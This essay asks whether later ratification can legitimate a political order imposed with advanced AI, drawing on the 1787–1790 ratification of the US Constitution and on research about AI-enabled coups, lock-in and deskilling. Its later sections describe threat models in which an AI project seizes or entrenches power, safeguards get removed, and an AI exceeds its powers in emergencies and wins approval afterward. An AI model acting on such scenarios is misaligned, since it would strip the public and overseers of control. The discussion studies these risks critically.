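# Whether later ratification means anything when rejecting an AI-imposed order is infeasible

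## What does it mean to ratify a political order after it has been imposed?

Ratification is formal approval of a political order by the people who live under it, or by their representatives. Approval usually comes first. A convention drafts a constitution, voters or delegates accept it, and the new government starts work. But sometimes a group takes power without any right to it under the existing rules, governs for a while, and then asks the governed to approve. Philosophers since the seventeenth century have disagreed about what approval can do for a government that began by force. Advanced artificial intelligence makes the question harder, because some researchers think a few people with sufficiently capable AI systems could impose an order that nobody could later undo, and those people might still hold a vote on it.

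Suppose a project that builds advanced AI uses its systems to take over a country. No law allows this, and nobody outside the project has agreed to it. The project governs for five years, then holds a referendum on whether its rule should stand. The ballot is secret, the count is honest, and 93 per cent vote yes.

In version A, if the noes had won, the country could have restored the old constitution within months. In version B, it can't go back, because everything from food deliveries to hospitals now runs on the project's systems and a "no" would bring collapse. Version C is the same as version B, except that voters also get most of their information and advice from those systems.

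The figure is the same in each version, but few people would interpret it the same way in all of them. In version A it looks like a strong endorsement. In version B it might show little more than that voters want to keep eating, and in version C it may be unclear whose opinion the ballots express.

### The terms

A *founding* is an act that sets up a new political order. From here on, the word refers only to acts that lacked authority under the old rules, as the project's takeover did. An *AI-founded order* is one that people using advanced AI, or AI systems themselves, impose without prior authority from those it governs. The project's regime is one. The referendum in year five is its *ratification*, though a vote by an elected assembly could also have served.

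The *fallback*, which political scientists call the reversion point, is what happens if the answer is no. When union members vote on a pay offer, the fallback may be last year's wages or the closure of the factory. The same majority for the offer means something different in each case.

A *feasible rejection* is one that those in charge would carry out and that would leave people with a fallback they could bear. In version A, rejection would be infeasible if the project intended to ignore a defeat, even though the old constitution was ready to use. In version B, rejection is infeasible even if the project is sincere and would switch its systems off immediately after a defeat, because people could not bear the fallback.

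*Legitimacy* means the right to rule, which is different from being accepted or obeyed. Everyone in a port may obey the gang that controls it, though the gang has no right to rule. The word also has a second sense, easily confused with the first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber. He called a regime legitimate when its people believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Most political philosophers instead mean a standard that a regime can fail to meet however many people believe in it. In Weber's sense, a sincere 93 per cent vote comes close to settling whether the project is legitimate. If legitimacy is a right, the vote is at most a reason to think the project has it, and it is hard to say how good a reason.

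Governing well does not make a government legitimate either. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes the freedom of all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. On this view, a project could run a fair and prosperous country and still lack the right to run it. This could happen in the test case, since a capable AI project might govern well.

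Approval after the fact could have two separate effects. Its *forward effect* is to give the order authority from then on, so that citizens have a duty to obey the project's laws that they did not have before the referendum. Its *backward effect* is to undo or excuse the original wrong, so that the takeover no longer counts against the people who carried it out. A country could accept the forward effect without the backward one, and put the project's founders on trial while continuing to live under their constitution. James Madison claimed a backward effect for the ratification of the American Constitution, whose drafters, he admitted, had departed from their instructions in one respect. He wrote in *Federalist No. 40* that the people's disapproval of the plan "would destroy it forever; its approbation blot out antecedent errors and irregularities". But Madison's plan was still a proposal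 that the people could reject, whereas the project in the test case has already governed for five years when it asks for approval.

### What a "yes" can contain

Suppose a builder mends the roof of a house while the owner is abroad. If she had phoned and asked him to do it, she would have *authorised* the work beforehand and he would have done nothing wrong. If she didn't, she may inspect the work when she returns and tell him that she accepts it as if she had ordered it, and will pay. That is *consent afterwards*. Or she may be *glad about the result*, because the bedroom stayed dry, but still think he had no right to be on her roof. Or she may pay only because he has her keys and she wants them back, which is *compliance*.

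The project in the test case had no authorisation. The 93 per cent probably includes people who consented, people who were glad and people who were merely complying, and a ballot paper does not distinguish between them.

John Locke held that authority starts out with individuals and passes to a government only through their consent. John Rawls later distinguished in Locke's theory between "originating" consent to setting up a political authority and "joining" consent, which bears on how the regime performs once it exists. In the year-five referendum, people who never gave originating consent are asked for something like joining consent. A large part of the dispute over later ratification is about whether joining consent can substitute for originating consent.

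Gladness is a weaker basis if the contemporary Lockean John Simmons is right. Simmons distinguishes the justification of states, which requires only that having a state be morally better than having none, from the legitimacy of a particular state, which depends on its citizens' actual consent. Gladness about the result bears on justification. Nearly everybody in version B has an excellent reason to prefer the project over collapse, but on Simmons's view that preference alone doesn't give the project a right to command them.

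Compliance does even less to make the project legitimate. A body that claims the right to rule, and that enough people go along with, has what philosophers such as Joseph Raz call effective or *de facto* authority. The project had this kind of authority from its first year, long before anyone voted.

### Why advanced AI comes into it

Nobody has yet used AI to found a political order. The worry concerns systems more capable than today's, usually described as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI with roughly the mental range of a human being. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", partly because, it argues, the term had become a moving goalpost. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes superintelligence as a system more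 intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. Even people who expect superintelligence soon speak of it as still on the way. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that it "is arriving" and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that a small group could found a political order with such systems. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and a workforce to keep the economy going, and these people can refuse. AI systems that could do all of this work and were loyal to one person would end that dependence. Strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working too. Forethought's researchers add that this would take AI far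 more capable than what existed when they wrote, and they call such a seizure of power "wholly illegitimate".

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power behind AI, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, for every copy of an AI system that can run today, more copies could run than there are people on Earth. They present this as an extrapolation with wide margins of error, and they take seriously the possibility that progress will level off near human ability.

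A second Forethought paper, *AGI and World Government* (2026), extends the argument from one country to the world. If AI systems sped up AI research enough, the first project to build AGI might pull so far ahead that it could dominate everyone else and decide for itself whether to give any power back. The author presents the argument as work in progress. Rivals may catch up, bottlenecks may slow everything down, and a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can step in first. The paper also recommends that such a project govern under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years. The problem of later approval can therefore arise even when everyone means well, because a coalition of democracies that followed this advice in good faith could still hold overwhelming power when it came to settle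 the permanent terms.

Nobody knows precisely how likely any of this is. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model that also relies on gut estimates, so it is better evidence that the worry is serious than of the exact probability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares the worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes of "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power" and calls for checks on both governments and companies. Others expect AGI to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and at a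 pace to which societies can adapt. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this is right. If it is, version B will probably remain hypothetical.

### Two answers

On one view, the 93 per cent approval does not give the project a right to rule, because a yes vote has force only if a no vote would have led to something else. The voters in version B would rather have the project than collapse, but they would have said the same of almost any ruler who had become indispensable in the same way, and the project had made itself indispensable. If approval under those conditions conferred a right to rule, a usurper's best course would be to destroy the alternatives and then hold a vote.

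The opposite answer is that approval can bind, or at least inform, even when rejection is infeasible. Thomas Hobbes thought that people who promise to obey a power that threatens them create a sovereign just as legitimate as one they set up by agreement among themselves, provided that the sovereign protects them. *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, a paper in political philosophy, relies on citizens' attitudes instead of promises made under threat. It argues that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use its coercive power over them, and that this licence is distinct from consent. Such affirmation does not obviously require the option to leave, since people can wholeheartedly affirm a country that they could never have left. Even a vote that confers no right may be informative. A result of 93 per cent would be very different evidence about life under the project from a result of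 40 per cent, although in version B neither could safely remove it.

David Hume's objection to Locke also supports this side. Hume observed that states have almost always arisen from violence, so if a right to rule requires consent that is free and can be refused, hardly any government has ever had that right. He preferred to justify governments by their good consequences. For anyone who follows him, the referendum matters only as a sign of how well the project governs.

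How much this dispute matters therefore depends on the role of consent in legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Raz, distinguishes three possibilities. Consent may be a necessary condition of legitimate authority, in which case an empty "yes" leaves the project in version B without any right to rule, however well it governs. Legitimacy may instead rest on other conditions that only a government with its people's consent could meet. A vote is then evidence that those conditions are met, and the problem with versions B and C is that they make this evidence hard to interpret. Finally, people may have a duty to consent to a government that meets the right conditions. David Estlund defends a view of this kind, on which a refusal to consent can be invalid. Being unable to refuse would then be a much smaller defect.

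Those who call the vote empty still have to say whether the project in version B could ever acquire a right to rule, or whether it and all its successors would govern without one for as long as the country depends on their systems. Those who think a vote can bind people even when it cannot change anything have to explain what it adds that five years of quiet obedience did not.

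## What could Americans fall back on when they ratified the Constitution?

The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that had joined the thirteen states since 1781, but they wrote a new constitution instead. Under the Articles, Congress had to propose any amendment and all thirteen state legislatures had to approve it. The delegates bypassed this rule and asked specially elected state conventions to ratify the Constitution. Approval by nine states would be enough to start the new government.

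Under the Articles, one state's refusal kept the existing union in place for everybody, but under the new nine-state rule, a state that refused could be left outside a union formed by the others. The dates and votes below come from *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution* (Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues, 2013), a collection of the period's records.

| State | Ratified | Vote | Fallback on that day |
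|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 7 December 1787 | 30–0 | The Articles |
| Pennsylvania | 12 December 1787 | 46–23 | The Articles |
| New Jersey | 18 December 1787 | 38–0 | The Articles |
| Georgia | 31 December 1787 | 26–0 | The Articles |
| Connecticut | 9 January 1788 | 128–40 | The Articles |
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187–168 | The Articles |
| Maryland | 26 April 1788 | 63–11 | The Articles |
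| South Carolina | 23 May 1788 | 149–73 | The Articles |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57–47 | The Articles, with eight states ready to leave them |
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 | The Articles, which nine states had voted to replace |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 | Staying out while Congress prepared the new government |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194–77 | Staying out of a working federal government |
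| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 | Staying out alone, with a trade ban pending |

### The first nine states

If Delaware's convention had voted no, the state would have remained under the Articles of Confederation. The Confederation Congress was still meeting, and in July 1787, during the Philadelphia Convention, it had passed the Northwest Ordinance to govern the western lands. States could also delay their decision. New Hampshire's convention met in February 1788, adjourned without a vote, and reconvened in June, when the Articles were still in force.

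Several of these conventions could easily have gone the other way. In Massachusetts, ten delegates changing sides would have defeated the Constitution.

The Articles were still a poor fallback. Congress could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money, which their legislatures did not always provide. In 1782 Rhode Island alone rejected an amendment that would have let Congress collect a tariff to pay the war debt, and the amendment failed because it needed every state's approval.

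### Were the Articles still a real alternative?

Federalists, as supporters of the Constitution called themselves, said that the Articles of Confederation were finished and that the choice was between the new union and no union. In September 1787, before any state had elected a convention, leading Federalists in Pennsylvania argued that nobody need respect the Confederation's rules for amendment because it was already, in Hugh Henry Brackenridge's phrase, under "sentence of death". The historian Jack Rakove's *The Super-Legality of the Constitution* gives some reason to believe him. Attempts to amend the Articles began a few weeks before the Articles took effect, and none won the approval of all thirteen states. The legislatures were also unlikely to approve any large transfer of their own power to Congress.

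But Brackenridge and his allies were trying to replace the Articles, so they had an interest in saying the Articles had already failed. The old union could still adapt without formal amendment. Individual states gave up their claims to western land, as Rakove notes, and by 1784 Congress had effective control of the Northwest Territory. Rhode Island, which is usually blamed for obstructing reform, approved a revised tariff in March 1786 and had voted to give Congress temporary power over commerce. The Confederation was weak, and perhaps getting weaker, but it is hard to show that it was beyond repair.

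Many opponents, known as Antifederalists, did not want to keep the Articles as they stood, but they wanted the Constitution amended before ratification or reconsidered by a second convention. New York's convention ratified but sent the other states a letter calling for a second convention, and Virginia made the same request to Congress that November. Nobody had promised these opponents that rejecting the Constitution would lead to another attempt. Massachusetts partly got around this problem by ratifying and recommending amendments in the same vote. South Carolina, New Hampshire, Virginia and New York also recommended amendments when they ratified, but none of these recommendations were binding.

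Federalists doubted that trying again would produce anything better. A writer in the *Providence Gazette*, signing as "A Farmer", asked whether the Antifederalists could agree on what was wrong with the plan, and whether a country that waited for a constitution without objections would ever have one. No second convention met, so his doubts about it were never tested. He was too pessimistic about amendments. Madison proposed a bill of rights to the new Congress in June 1789, Congress sent twelve amendments to the states in September, and ten of them were in force by the end of 1791. Opponents had been right that the terms could improve, but they improved after most states had given up their power to refuse.

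What Americans could fall back on also affects the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's well-known theory of how the Constitution became legitimate. Ackerman calls the Federalists' enterprise "flagrantly illegal" and argues that they made up for this by winning the support of institutions and voters at each stage. *Our Unconventional Founding*, which he wrote with Neal Katyal, gives a detailed history of 1787 and 1788. Rakove thinks the charge of illegality misses how much the framers drew on ideas about constitution-making that Americans had worked out since 1776. Allen (2020), in *Constitutional Ruminations*, goes further and argues that the framers consistently deferred to the established authorities. Ackerman's theory relies mostly on the stages of approval, and these can do less to make the Constitution legitimate if the later ones offered a worse choice than the earlier ones.

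### After the ninth vote

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788. On 2 July the Confederation Congress received official notice and appointed a committee to put the Constitution into operation, and in September it set the dates for choosing a president and opening the government that would replace it. A state could still refuse to ratify, but it could no longer usefully keep the Articles of Confederation, because they had been an agreement with the states that were leaving.

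Virginia voted four days after New Hampshire. News of New Hampshire's vote took three days to reach Rhode Island, so the delegates in Richmond, much farther away, probably hadn't heard it. If so, they were weighing the Constitution against a fallback that had largely disappeared while they debated. New York's delegates, who voted a month later, must have known that New Hampshire had ratified. If two of them had switched from yes to no, New York would have stayed out.

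North Carolina did stay out. On 2 August 1788 its convention declined to ratify until Congress and a second federal convention had considered its amendments. The new Congress opened on 4 March 1789, and North Carolina remained outside for more than eight months after that. A second state convention then ratified by 194 to 77, about eight weeks after Congress had approved the twelve amendments. Rejection was feasible, since the refusal stood, the state survived it, and the terms were better when it reconsidered. North Carolina was not solely responsible for the better terms, because several states that had already ratified had also asked for amendments. The second federal convention it wanted never took place.

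### Rhode Island

Rhode Island had refused to send delegates to the Philadelphia convention. The Country party controlled the state's government. It had issued paper money in 1786 and used it to pay off the state's war debt after the money had lost much of its value. The legislature also declined to call a ratifying convention, and instead put the Constitution to a vote of the freemen (broadly, the men with enough property to vote) in their town meetings on 24 March 1788.

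Rhode Island's voters rejected the Constitution by 2,714 to 238, according to an earlier volume of the *Documentary History* by Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues (2011). (The reference publisher EBSCO gives 2,708 to 237.) Only two of the thirty towns were in favour. The 92 per cent vote against exaggerates the opposition, because many Federalists boycotted the vote, especially in Providence and Newport. Voting no also carried little risk, because only six states had ratified and the Articles of Confederation were still in force.

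The pressure on Rhode Island to ratify grew slowly at first. Between February 1788 and October 1789 the lower house of its legislature defeated seven motions for a convention. The new federal government opened in March 1789, but a motion that month still failed by 36 to 19. Federal law now treated Rhode Island as a foreign country, however, and its ships faced the duties on foreign ships. Providence and Newport petitioned Congress for an exemption in August, and the legislature did the same in September.

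On 29 October 1789 Rhode Island's lower house again rejected a convention, by 39 to 17. Eleven weeks later it voted for one by 32 to 11. Two events may explain the change. The state had finished paying off its debt in September, so the Country party had less to lose by joining, and in December newspapers reported that North Carolina had ratified, which left Rhode Island alone. Legislators were clearly concerned about isolation, since they sent Congress the act calling the convention together with a request for further favours on trade. Even then the upper house tied, and Governor John Collins cast the deciding vote. He later told George Washington that the vote had cost him his office, and asked to be made customs collector at Newport.

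Rhode Island's convention met in March 1790 with an Antifederalist majority and voted 41 to 28 to adjourn until late May without deciding. The Senate lost patience and on 18 May voted 13 to 8 for a bill that would have banned all goods coming from the state, by land or water, from 1 July. The bill would also have barred Rhode Island's ships from American ports and American ships from Rhode Island's, except in distress. Smugglers would have forfeited their cargoes and the ships, carriages, horses and oxen that carried them. The state would also have had to pay 25,000 dollars for its share of the old union's expenses.

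William Maclay, a Federalist senator from Pennsylvania who opposed the bill, wrote in his journal that some of its supporters admitted Rhode Island was independent and did not deny that they meant to force it to ratify. One supporter, Ralph Izard of South Carolina, offered to accept any method "less arbitrary and Tyrannical" that would achieve the same end. Maclay told the Senate that the bill was an appeal to fear, and likened it to a robber's use of a dagger. In his notes, Senator Pierce Butler compared it with the Boston Port Bill, by which Parliament had closed Boston's harbour in 1774. North Carolina had itself been outside the union six months earlier, and its two senators split over the bill.

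The bill also had a serious defence. Rhode Island was in effect taxing its neighbours by collecting duties on imports that they consumed, it paid nothing towards the common debt, and goods smuggled through it undercut federal revenue. Abraham Baldwin, a congressman from Georgia, thought that the other states might have left a more distant place alone, but that self-preservation did not allow it here. An unnamed member of Congress was more brutal, writing to a Rhode Islander that the state's independence "cannot be maintained a Minute longer than the Union shall permit". Whether withholding trade from a neighbour is coercion or only a refusal to continue a favour depends on one's theory of consent.

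The pressure had fallen unevenly within the state. George Benson, a Providence merchant who wanted to ratify, wrote on 21 May that the existing restrictions hurt only those who had long favoured joining. He and his friends almost looked forward to the Senate's bill because it would make their opponents suffer too. Duties on shipping fell on the ports, but a complete ban would also have hurt inland farmers, who sold barley, butter and cheese to other states and had supplied most of the votes against the Constitution.

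The ports then threatened to leave the state. On 24 May, the day the convention was due to reassemble in Newport, a Providence town meeting resolved that if the delegates rejected the Constitution or put off the decision again, individual towns had a right to ask Congress for the privileges and protection of the union. The meeting authorised Providence's delegates to plan such a request with those from Newport and any other willing towns. So even independence was a doubtful fallback for Rhode Island, since the state might have lost its main ports.

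On 26 May the convention voted 36 to 29 against another adjournment. On the morning of the 29th nobody could be sure of the result. That day a town meeting in Portsmouth instructed its delegates to ratify, warning that delay would bring "a stopage of Trade", but one of the town's four delegates voted no. Middletown withdrew its earlier instructions, replaced a delegate who had resigned, and told its two delegates to vote yes. They did, and the Constitution passed by 34 to 32, though it would have failed by the same margin if they had voted no.

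It is hard to tell how much the Senate's bill influenced Rhode Island's vote. The roll calls printed by Kaminski and colleagues show that four delegates who had wanted to adjourn on 26 May voted to ratify on 29 May. Without them the Constitution would have lost. The text of the bill had appeared in Rhode Island's newspapers on 20 May, so they had almost certainly read it or heard about it. But the bill was not law. The House of Representatives was holding it up, and the French vice consul in New York thought the delay was deliberate, to give the convention time. The governor was already telling Washington that the state would soon ratify. Theodore Foster, a Providence Federalist, believed that many Antifederalists "wish the Business done but do not love to do it themselves". For these men, the threat may have been as much an excuse to ratify as a reason.

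Madison had promised that the people's disapproval would destroy the plan. But by May 1790, Rhode Island's disapproval would have left the Constitution in force everywhere else. The states that had already ratified had caused this, first by dissolving the old union and then by threatening to cut off what remained of Rhode Island's alternative to joining. So although Delaware and Rhode Island approved the same text, they had very different alternatives to it.

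Rhode Island still had more to fall back on than the voters in version B of the test case, where a "no" would bring collapse. It had its own governor, courts, taxes and farms, none of which depended on the federal government. Refusing would have made the state poorer and might have split it, but 32 of the 66 delegates were prepared to take that risk. Rhode Island had the worst fallback of any state and also the closest vote, so a bad fallback doesn't always produce a large majority. People disagree about how bad the fallback is, and some will accept large losses to say no.

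### The people nobody asked

The fallback mattered only to people who had a vote. Women, enslaved people, Native nations and, in most states, men without enough property had almost no part in choosing delegates to the ratifying conventions. The Constitution nevertheless counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating House seats, so slaveholding states gained representatives by counting people who could not vote for them.

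In his 2026 law review note *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, Nyberg concludes that a constitution founded this way lacks authority unless it leaves people a workable means of remaking it, and he thinks the American one leaves them none. The legal scholar Richard Markovits regards the exclusions as dismal exceptions to a sincere commitment to equal respect. Nyberg replies that admirable principles cannot bind people if the founders had no right to impose them. People excluded from voting also had a different fallback from the voters. For an enslaved person in South Carolina in May 1788, slavery would have continued whether the convention voted yes or no.

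## What could make an AI-founded order impossible to reject?

Rhode Island could seriously consider refusing the Constitution in 1790 because it still had its own farms, taxes and courts. People under an AI-founded order might have nothing like that to return to, or no way to return to it. Researchers have described several ways this could happen, but most of this is conjecture, and the few existing measurements cover individual skills and today's AI companies rather than whole countries.

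### Four ways a "no" can fail

Rejection is *impossible* if nothing the governed could do, even all together, would remove the order. It is *ruinous* if people could remove the order but could not bear what came next. It is *deadlocked* if people could bear what came next as long as enough of them acted together, but they have no way to organise. It is *forgotten* if people could remove the order but it no longer occurs to them to try.

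These obstacles take different amounts of time to overcome. A deadlock can end within weeks, as it did in East Germany in 1989, when people who had privately disliked their government for years saw from the size of the crowds how many others felt the same. A country that has lost the ability to run its own hospitals cannot regain it that quickly, however many people protest.

In the test case, version A is not on this scale if the project would hand over power after losing. If the project intended to ignore the result, rejection would be deadlocked if people could force it out by acting together, and impossible if they couldn't.

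In version B, rejecting the order would be ruinous, though how ruinous depends on speed. Switching off the project's systems the morning after the vote would bring collapse. Replacing them over fifteen years might be bearable, but the work would be expensive and worthwhile only if nearly everybody joined in. Over a longer period, then, the obstacle may be a deadlock.

Rejecting the order would be just as ruinous in Version C, and voters are also starting to forget that they could reject it, because they get most of their news and advice from the systems they are judging. They have not forgotten yet, since the question is still on a ballot and some voters did not answer yes.

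### Rulers who no longer need their people

Mass refusal has sometimes worked even without elections, because rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments attentive to their people. It draws on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed taxes, soldiers and workers from their populations. Dependence also limits the use of force, because a government cannot treat its police and army, or the communities they come from, too badly, and individual officers can refuse an order.

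AI could make a government less dependent on its people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, and one with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear a mutiny. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him take power.

The nearest thing to evidence is the record of rentier states, which live on oil or other income from abroad and need less from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as an example of governments becoming more independent of the people they govern. The comparison is loose, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so democratic institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its citizens, even if that dependence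 may have helped create them.

Rulers can make rejection infeasible without full automation. According to research reviewed in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), authoritarian governments that last tend to combine subtle manipulation with targeted repression, including harassment and threats that deter opposition before it spreads. This works because people who never see others object cannot tell how many would join them, so each waits for others to act. AI surveillance could make such methods cheaper and more precise. Rejection would become impossible only if machines could also do the work of people who might otherwise change sides.

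A country could restore the old check only by making its rulers need people again. Forethought's researchers suggest keeping human officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, buying military AI from several independent suppliers, training it to refuse unlawful orders, and giving humans an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. After a successful founding, only the founders could put them back.

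### A project that nobody else can check

Foreign enemies, rival factions and neighbours willing to shelter opponents have often limited what rulers could do to their people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might escape such limits and become a de facto government, whether or not it set out to.

The argument begins with a decision any such project must make about whose instructions its AGI follows when instructions conflict. The obvious answer is the project's own governing board, which would then control both that AGI and the systems it helped to build. If the project pulled as far ahead as the paper suggests it could, the board would in effect govern everyone else too, unless others quickly stepped in.

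Each step could fail. Developers would need to be able to make an AGI do what they intend, which the author assumes they can. Progress would also have to be fast, continue for a long time and depend little on anyone outside the project. The author calls this scenario speculative and claims only that nobody can yet rule it out.

Other countries could end the project's lead by threatening war, or by withholding the components needed to make advanced chips, until the project gave them its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). This would be harder against an alliance of governments, which would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. The paper still favours an alliance, partly because several governments can stop one another from turning the project into a dictatorship. So an alliance that makes the founding more acceptable to its members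 could also make it harder for everyone else to refuse.

Some concentration among AI developers is already visible. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of AI systems, though no single company had left the others behind. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to some 50 vetted partners. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, accepts that this may have been responsible but objects that one private firm made the decision alone. The episode is evidence that a company can have a capability the public lacks, but weak evidence that any company could keep such a lead over its rivals, let alone over governments.

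### An economy that cannot run without the systems

Version A's old constitution could return within months because people still know how to operate it. A fallback needs judges, nurses, engineers and clerks who stay in practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode their skills without anybody planning it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not. Students stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which gives employers another reason to use machines.

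Some of the few measurements come from doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland and is careful about what the study shows.

In examinations done without AI, the share in which those doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before AI came into routine use to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall, and the review found no other direct evidence. A later search would find a conflicting result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective trial of 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, in which unaided detection of polyps did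 not change significantly after the doctors had used AI.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to work out where such losses would lead. Their model follows human skill, H, and the share of work that people hand over to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which depends on practice, and practice decreases as D grows. Learning also builds on the skill people already have, except for a small amount ε (0.01 in the model) that represents teaching people from scratch. The second term is forgetting, and α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting. In a second equation, people hand over more work as AI outperforms them and as others hand over more.

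In the simulations, average skill settles above 0.80 as long as AI's ability stays below 0.80 on the same scale. With AI at 0.90, skill settles at 0.16. Park and colleagues call this collapse practically irreversible, because people with almost no skill have almost nothing to build on, and they estimate a recovery time of about 1/(αε), or 100/α. But their own equation implies that if people stopped using AI altogether, skill would grow slowly at first and then faster, and would be halfway back after about 4.6/α, some twenty times sooner. In the model, skill stays low more because nobody stops delegating while AI remains better than they are than because recovery is impossible.

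The model also has little data behind it. For each of four fields, including aviation and medicine, Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to a single measurement, and they acknowledge that such a fit cannot test the model. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. But the scores run to 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools, and could have fallen for reasons other than delegation.

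They propose practice as the remedy. In their simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves most of their skill. A country could also keep the systems and change who controls them, just as it can replace the company that runs its power stations while still depending on them. Version B is ruinous partly because only the project can operate the systems everyone relies on. Stanger already sees a small version of this problem, because people cannot take their history with one company's AI to a competitor, and the company can change its rules without asking them. She wants users to be able to move that history between providers as they move a phone number.

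### Government that nobody can check

Few legislators could set interest rates well, but they can see whether inflation has met its target, question the central bank's officials and replace its leaders. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses this example to explain how people control experts who know more than they do. When one check fails, another may still work, so legislators may still be able to replace the leaders of a secretive bank. Rost argues that all the checks would fail together under a superintelligent system, because each depends on people being able to judge how well the system is doing.

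He separates opacity from incomprehensibility. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, even though its developer kept its workings secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not help with a system whose reasoning no human could follow. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder possibility, in which AI systems write and interpret laws so complicated that citizens need AI to understand what they require.

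People in this position might have the legal right to switch the system off, and a working switch, but no way of telling when to use it. They also couldn't judge what the fallback would be like, except by asking the system. Rost adds that a capable system might exceed its powers in an emergency and handle it so well that people later approve of what it did. Each such approval would make it easier to expect another.

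Better tools for reading AI systems' reasoning would reverse opacity. Rost also suggests having several AI systems check one another and limiting AI's authority to matters where people can judge the results. He thinks incomprehensible government would need new political theory as well as better institutions.

Rost considers the objection that his tests come from democratic theory and assume that citizens can understand their rulers, so a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can be passed, but it leaves open whether citizens need to understand their rulers in the way the tests require. Most voters today do not understand monetary policy and rely on other people who do. The greater danger may be a government that no trusted human understands.

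### Goals that enforce themselves

Even very secure rulers die, and their successors want different things. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could end this source of change. A dominant power could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, and give it control of the police and army. The power could store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically run the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goal. MacAskill compares consulting the original to letting the Supreme Court ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

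*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) claims that advanced AI would make it technically possible for institutions to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This depends on engineers learning to give AI systems exact goals and keep those goals stable, and no experiment could yet confirm that such an institution would last even a century.

Lock-in could begin before any of this technology exists. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. In the test case, the referendum in year five might therefore come too late, even if the project's control still looked temporary. He also suggests that rulers could design later generations to approve of the regime, so that people would no longer think of rejecting it.

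An order of this kind would be impossible for the governed to reject but might be easy for its founders to change. MacAskill points out that rulers who could give up power at any time, but never will, are among the central cases people mean by lock-in. The order could be undone most simply if its founders changed their minds, or if they had included a way to amend it in the AGI's original goals. Otherwise, undoing it would probably take an outside rival.

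### How strong are the doubts?

Many regimes that expected to last for ever have collapsed. The Nazis' thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union dissolved despite its secret police and nuclear weapons. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux, but replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He argues that the causes of past upheaval, such as the deaths of rulers, foreign rivals, new inventions and leaders' mistakes, could all weaken. The analogy is not evidence that they will, and he says he isn't confident of it, only that it is likely enough to matter.

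In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies to an earlier version of the argument. He objects that it requires a single power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. He thinks this could come close to happening only if one AI system suddenly improved itself far beyond all others, which he doubts will happen. This is a good objection to lock-in over millions of years, but it does less to reassure the voters in version B, who may never get another chance to refuse even if the order lasts only fifty years.

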